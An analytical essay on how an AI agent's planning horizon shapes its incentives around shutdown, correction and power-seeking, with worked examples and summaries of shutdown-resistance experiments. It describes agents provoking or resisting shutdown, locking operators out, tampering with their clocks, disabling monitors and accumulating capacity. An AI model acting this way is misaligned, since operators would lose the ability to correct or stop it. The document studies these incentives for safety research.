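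No single shutdown reward makes all the receding-horizon agent's selves indifferent to being stopped. Self 90 needs 20 units to accept being stopped at step 90, but self 89 needs only 19 because it collects a unit at step 89 first. If operators offer 20, self 89 would rather be stopped at step 90 than keep running, so it has reason to provoke a shutdown. It would like a shutdown at step 108 even more, since it could then collect 19 units of ordinary reward before the shutdown reward.

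### Tests on language models

Published shutdown tests do not compare fixed-deadline and receding-horizon agents. Thorstad reviews the most thorough test, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In a follow-up by other researchers, telling three models exactly how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. Thorstad concludes that these results are weak evidence about catastrophes, partly because the task involved no serious harm.

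*ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded runs of AI agents, using six scenarios that resemble real interruptions. Some agents that did not comply said they were putting their task first. An agent that wants to finish a task has a stake in continuing to run only until the task ends, much like a fixed-deadline agent whose deadline is uncertain. Researchers could use the same method to test whether resistance fades as a deadline approaches, by inserting the request at different times before the deadline.

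### What binding does for the operators

If the agent with $H=20$ builds a binding successor at step 50, the successor's deadline is step 69. Stopping it at step 60 costs it ten units, where an unbound agent would lose twenty, and stopping it at step 70 costs it nothing. An agent that would have had a reason to resist shutdown for as long as it ran has replaced itself with one whose reason expires. (What the successor does after its deadline is another matter, since its maker had no preference about that.)

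An end date could also make the successor easier to check. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no general procedure can verify whether an arbitrary hacked agent is safe, but that an audit over a finite number of steps is tractable. This would help operators only if they switched the successor off at its deadline, because a deadline in an agent's goal does not stop the agent from acting afterwards.

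An agent might protect its successor's weights by making them read-only, deleting the tool for editing them or moving the successor to another machine. These steps stop a later self from changing the deadline, but the main danger is that they can also stop the operators from fixing a mistake in the goal.

The spending problem shows how this could happen without any hostility to the operators. Take the agents with 900 units, $T=3$ and $H=3$, and suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that operators will correct the agent's goal just before step 2. By the agent's original standards, each unit it spends after the correction counts as half a unit. The most that each agent would pay for a lock is then:

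| Kind of lock | Fixed deadline, $T=3$ | Receding horizon, $H=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| binds later selves, operators can still correct | 0 | 300 |
| binds later selves and shuts operators out | 21 | 314 |

If the only available lock shuts everyone out and using it means giving up 100 units, the fixed-deadline agent will leave itself open to correction, while the receding-horizon agent will use the lock. Nearly all of the lock's value to the receding-horizon agent comes from protection against its own later selves, and the operators lose their access as a side effect.

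The table also suggests that operators could remedy this by offering the receding-horizon agent a lock that they can open. The agent will prefer that lock if it gives up about 20 fewer units to use it than to use one that shuts the operators out. Forbidding the agent to bind itself might instead lead it to choose a lock they don't control. Offering a lock becomes less reliable as the agent expects larger or more frequent corrections, because shutting the operators out is then worth more to it.

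### A successor near its deadline

A binding successor also considers less of the future as its deadline approaches. In the spending problem, it leaves nothing in the account after step 3, whereas an unbound agent would leave about 267 units. If those units represent the operators' money or their customers' goodwill, the operators may prefer the unbound agent.

The same goes for delayed harm. Suppose an action brings 1 unit now and costs 10 units at the next step. An unbound agent with $H=20$ declines at every step, because its horizon always includes the next step. The successor with its deadline at step 69 declines through step 68 and accepts at step 69.

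Operators also lose a way to influence the bound successor. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a framework for personal AI agents that run for a long time, notes that anything that makes continued operation valuable to an agent also makes termination a loss to it. Operators can therefore threaten to withhold the twenty units that the receding-horizon agent stands to lose if it misbehaves. The bound successor has neither the motive to resist termination nor the motive to behave well to avoid it.

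The framework deals with this partly by letting the owner reset the agent's continuity without negotiating, which lowers the agent's stake, and partly by giving the agent little authority early on. Low early authority suits a fixed-deadline agent particularly well, since it has the most to lose at the start. A binding successor would instead need its permissions to shrink towards the deadline, when it has the least reason to care about consequences.

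### Agents that ignore their own inconsistency

All this assumes an agent that foresees its later behavior. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues separate such agents from ones that ignore their inconsistency. At step $k$, both kinds maximise

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k),$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $\Theta_k$ is the reward function in place at step $k$, and $m$ is the last step. As in the example with rocks and diamonds, agents that consider their inconsistency predict $S_t$ from the reward functions their later selves will have, while the others plan as if $\Theta_k$ will govern all their later actions.

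If the reward function doesn't affect the world directly and rewards depend only on the state of the world, only the considering agent may have reason to preserve its present reward function. The result for the considering agent also requires that its reward function reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might change the function just to learn from the user's reaction. The result for the ignoring agent doesn't require this condition, because that agent plans as if it will never observe its later reward functions.

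A moving window changes which dates count, as though someone replaced the agent's reward function at every step. Economists call an agent sophisticated if it anticipates such changes and naive if it does not. A naive receding-horizon agent would therefore not seek a binding successor, which makes naivety attractive as a safety measure. But the agent would also plan poorly, including by postponing endlessly in the stopping problem.

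Naivety about the window doesn't guarantee that the agent will accept correction, however. An agent can overlook its own drift and still notice that the operators are about to change its goal:

| | Ignores possible corrections | Foresees corrections |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignores its moving window** | seeks no lock | seeks a lock against operators |
| **Foresees its moving window** | seeks a lock against later selves, which may shut operators out too | seeks a lock against both |

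An agent that expects being switched off to end its rewards still counts shutdown as a loss of twenty units, however naive it is about its window. The 2018 review by Everitt and colleagues describes a stronger form of ignorance, in which designers build the agent to act as if it will never be shut down or have its software changed. Such an agent would have no reason to prevent either event, or to prepare for it, for example by leaving its work in a usable state.

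Everitt and colleagues think the choice of agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. A considering agent with a moving window has a further drawback, because it would protect a window its designers never meant to make permanent.

### Whether a capable agent would stay naive

In Everitt and colleagues' 2016 work on self-modification, an agent preserves its goals if it judges the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts the effects of modifying itself. The 2018 review states two more requirements. The agent must predict the future with a model of the world, which rules out model-free learners that learn the values of actions directly from experience. Its utility function must also not favour self-modification, and this requirement can fail when the agent is still learning that function.

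A more capable agent would probably predict its own behavior better, since its behavior is part of the world it predicts. An agent that keeps records would notice that it has planned a hundred times to stop at the next step and has never done so.

But knowing this does not necessarily change what the agent does. Everitt and colleagues note in the 2016 paper that an agent could model self-modification accurately and still choose by a value function that ignores the effects of self-modification. Such an agent is naive because of how it scores its options, so more knowledge would not make it sophisticated. It also would not want to become sophisticated, since a change to its later behavior makes no difference to those scores.

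This kind of naivety is still fragile. An agent that is indifferent to changing itself has no reason to avoid changes that would make it sophisticated, and it might make one by accident or while fixing something else. Training may also work against naivety, because developers who reward a system for what it achieves over a whole run reward it for anticipating its own later choices. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent ignoring its inconsistency optimises a hypothetical objective, which may limit how developers can train it.

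Developers also have a commercial reason to remove naivety, because an assistant that keeps putting off the last step of a job is a bad product. The easiest repair would be to make the agent better at predicting its own behavior, but that would give it a motive to bind its future self. Giving it weights that pass the consistency test would stop the postponement without creating that motive. Miller and Yampolskiy likewise urge programmers who can choose an AI's utility function to choose a time-consistent one.

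### A one-step goal that accepts correction

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) uses a one-step horizon to make an agent accept correction, and tries to keep the performance of a far-sighted agent. In AI safety, a "corrigible" agent is one that has no incentive to avoid being corrected or shut down. The method lets the agent refuse any update to its goal without penalty. It scores each action by the predicted long-run reward under the original goal if the agent refused updates, and adds a small bonus if the agent in fact accepts them. The agent maximises only this immediate score.

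In Hudson's main example, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and it can first make a detour to press a button that disables such requests. With invented values, the scores might look like this:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Score after the transformation, bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| press the button first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
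| press the button first, accept shutdown | 8 | 9 |
| go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 11 |

Both agents go straight, but the original agent refuses and the transformed agent accepts. Taking the detour never helps, because refusing would carry no penalty and the score is already calculated as if the agent refuses.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of cases with the ordinary goal and 1 per cent with the transformed goal. They cheated about 90 per cent of the time under both goals, so the method makes an agent easier to correct but does not make it behave well before it is corrected.

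Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have greatly reduced performance. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the transformed goal does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update. If this is also true in trained systems, it weakens the case for short windows as a safety measure, since short windows reduce performance by design.

An agent with a one-step goal gives no weight to what its successors do, so Hudson adds an extension to cover them. Under the extension, the agent can also refuse updates to any agents it creates, and it incurs a penalty for creating one that is not itself corrigible. The penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain under its original goal by creating one. The extension relies on a list of the actions that create incorrigible agents, and Hudson leaves open how to define such actions in general. Training a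 new network is easy to recognise, but hiring a contractor or signing a self-executing contract is harder.

The transformation might not remove an agent's motive to bind its later selves. Hudson's original goals use geometric discounting, so an agent with those goals would agree with its later selves. If the original goal were a moving 20-step window, an accurate prediction would give a high score to building a binding successor, so the transformed agent would build one. The penalty would still discourage successors that shut the operators out. Operators would want this combination because the successor would bind the agent's later selves but people could still override it.

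### Power through a series of short windows

An agent with a short window can accumulate as much power as a far-sighted one if each gain quickly makes up for the resources spent on it. A short window is supposed to discourage an agent from gathering power because the benefits of power usually come late. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* quotes a conjecture by Turner and colleagues that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense when their discount factor is close to 1, meaning they are very far-sighted.

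If an agent gains power as a by-product of its ordinary work, the length of its planning window hardly matters. A trading program whose profits add to its trading capital will accumulate capital at the same rate whether it plans a day or a year ahead.

Suppose instead that an agent must give up reward to grow. At each step, it can either work, which brings reward equal to its capacity, or invest, which brings no reward but raises its capacity by 10 per cent. Capacity starts at 1. Over 20 steps, the best plan is to invest for nine steps and then work for eleven, for a total reward of about 25.9. Working throughout would bring only 20.

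A naive agent with $H=20$ makes this plan at step 1 and invests. At each later step its window has moved, so it again plans nine steps of investment and invests. After 100 steps, its capacity is nearly 13,800 times what it was, and it has collected no reward. No single plan called for this much growth, since each had the agent start working within ten steps.

A sophisticated agent would avoid some of this. But if it expected its next 19 selves all to work, investing now would yield 20.9 units instead of 20, so its capacity would probably keep growing too, but more slowly.

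| Agent | Steps spent investing, out of the first 100 | Capacity reached |
|---|---|---|
| Receding horizon, $H=20$, naive | 100 | 13,800 |
| Fixed deadline, $T=100$ | 89 | 4,800 |
| Binding successor with its deadline at step 20 | 9 | 2.4 |

Binding greatly reduces the accumulation here, which may be the strongest argument for letting an agent bind itself. The fixed deadline does little good if it is far away. The result also depends on the returns to investment. If each investment raised capacity by only 5 per cent, the agent with $H=20$ would never invest, because the gain over the other 19 steps would not cover the reward it gave up, but the agent with $T=100$ would still invest for most of its life.

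An agent that wants to be switched off may gather power too. Vincent Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers AI systems that seek their own shutdown, so that if one escapes its restrictions, it turns itself off. Conitzer warns that such a system may accumulate power while it cannot shut itself down. Any capability that would let it gather dangerous power must therefore let it shut itself down first.

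### The clock and the rule

A deadline removes an agent's incentive to resist shutdown only if the agent is certain that the deadline has passed. Suppose an agent with $T=100$ is at step 150 but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that someone has tampered with its clock and that it is really at step 90. If the deadline has passed, nothing it does affects its total reward. It therefore chooses as if it were at step 90, and will give up as much reward to avoid shutdown as it would then. The 1 per cent probability reduces the expected loss from resisting and the expected gain by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is larger.

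If a fixed-deadline agent keeps even a slight doubt about the time, as any careful reasoner might, designers cannot rely on it being indifferent after the deadline. A receding-horizon agent doesn't have this problem, because its window always starts at the present step. But the problem arises when it builds a successor with a fixed deadline.

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a related effect in an agent that counts only the present step. Pressing a button brings the agent 1 unit but takes 10 units from every agent at a step after 1,000. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is past step 1,000, it does not press the button. An observer who knew that the agent had not reached step 1,000 might conclude that it cared about later steps.

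Whether an agent has reason to tamper with its clock depends on how its deadline is worded. If rewards count "while the clock reads 100 or less", the agent can gain 50 units by holding the clock at 100 for another 50 steps. If rewards count until the true date, slowing the clock would only mislead the agent, so it has reason to keep the clock accurate. It would also resist operators who set the clock forward to convince it that the deadline had passed.

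Copies of an agent may interpret the same rule differently. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI that sends a clone to another solar system at high speed. Less time passes for the clone, so if their preferences depend on elapsed time, the two will disagree when the clone returns. Similarly, a program that pauses for a week could disagree with its copies if its deadline counted running time. A rule that counts steps has a different weakness, because faster hardware runs more steps in a day.

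Operators can avoid much of this by not relying on the agent's belief about the date. A timer that cuts the power works whatever date the agent believes it is, provided the agent cannot reach the timer and has not moved its successor to another machine. A patient agent may well try to reach it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, observes that patience can strengthen an agent's incentive to manipulate its off-switch.

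Stopping an agent also takes preparation. The study notes that a train needs time to brake, whatever the rules are, and that one proposed design for AI agents works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the move to a safe state. A fixed-deadline agent that runs a factory gains nothing by preparing for the hours after its deadline, so its operators have to plan the handover themselves or reward the agent for preparing it.
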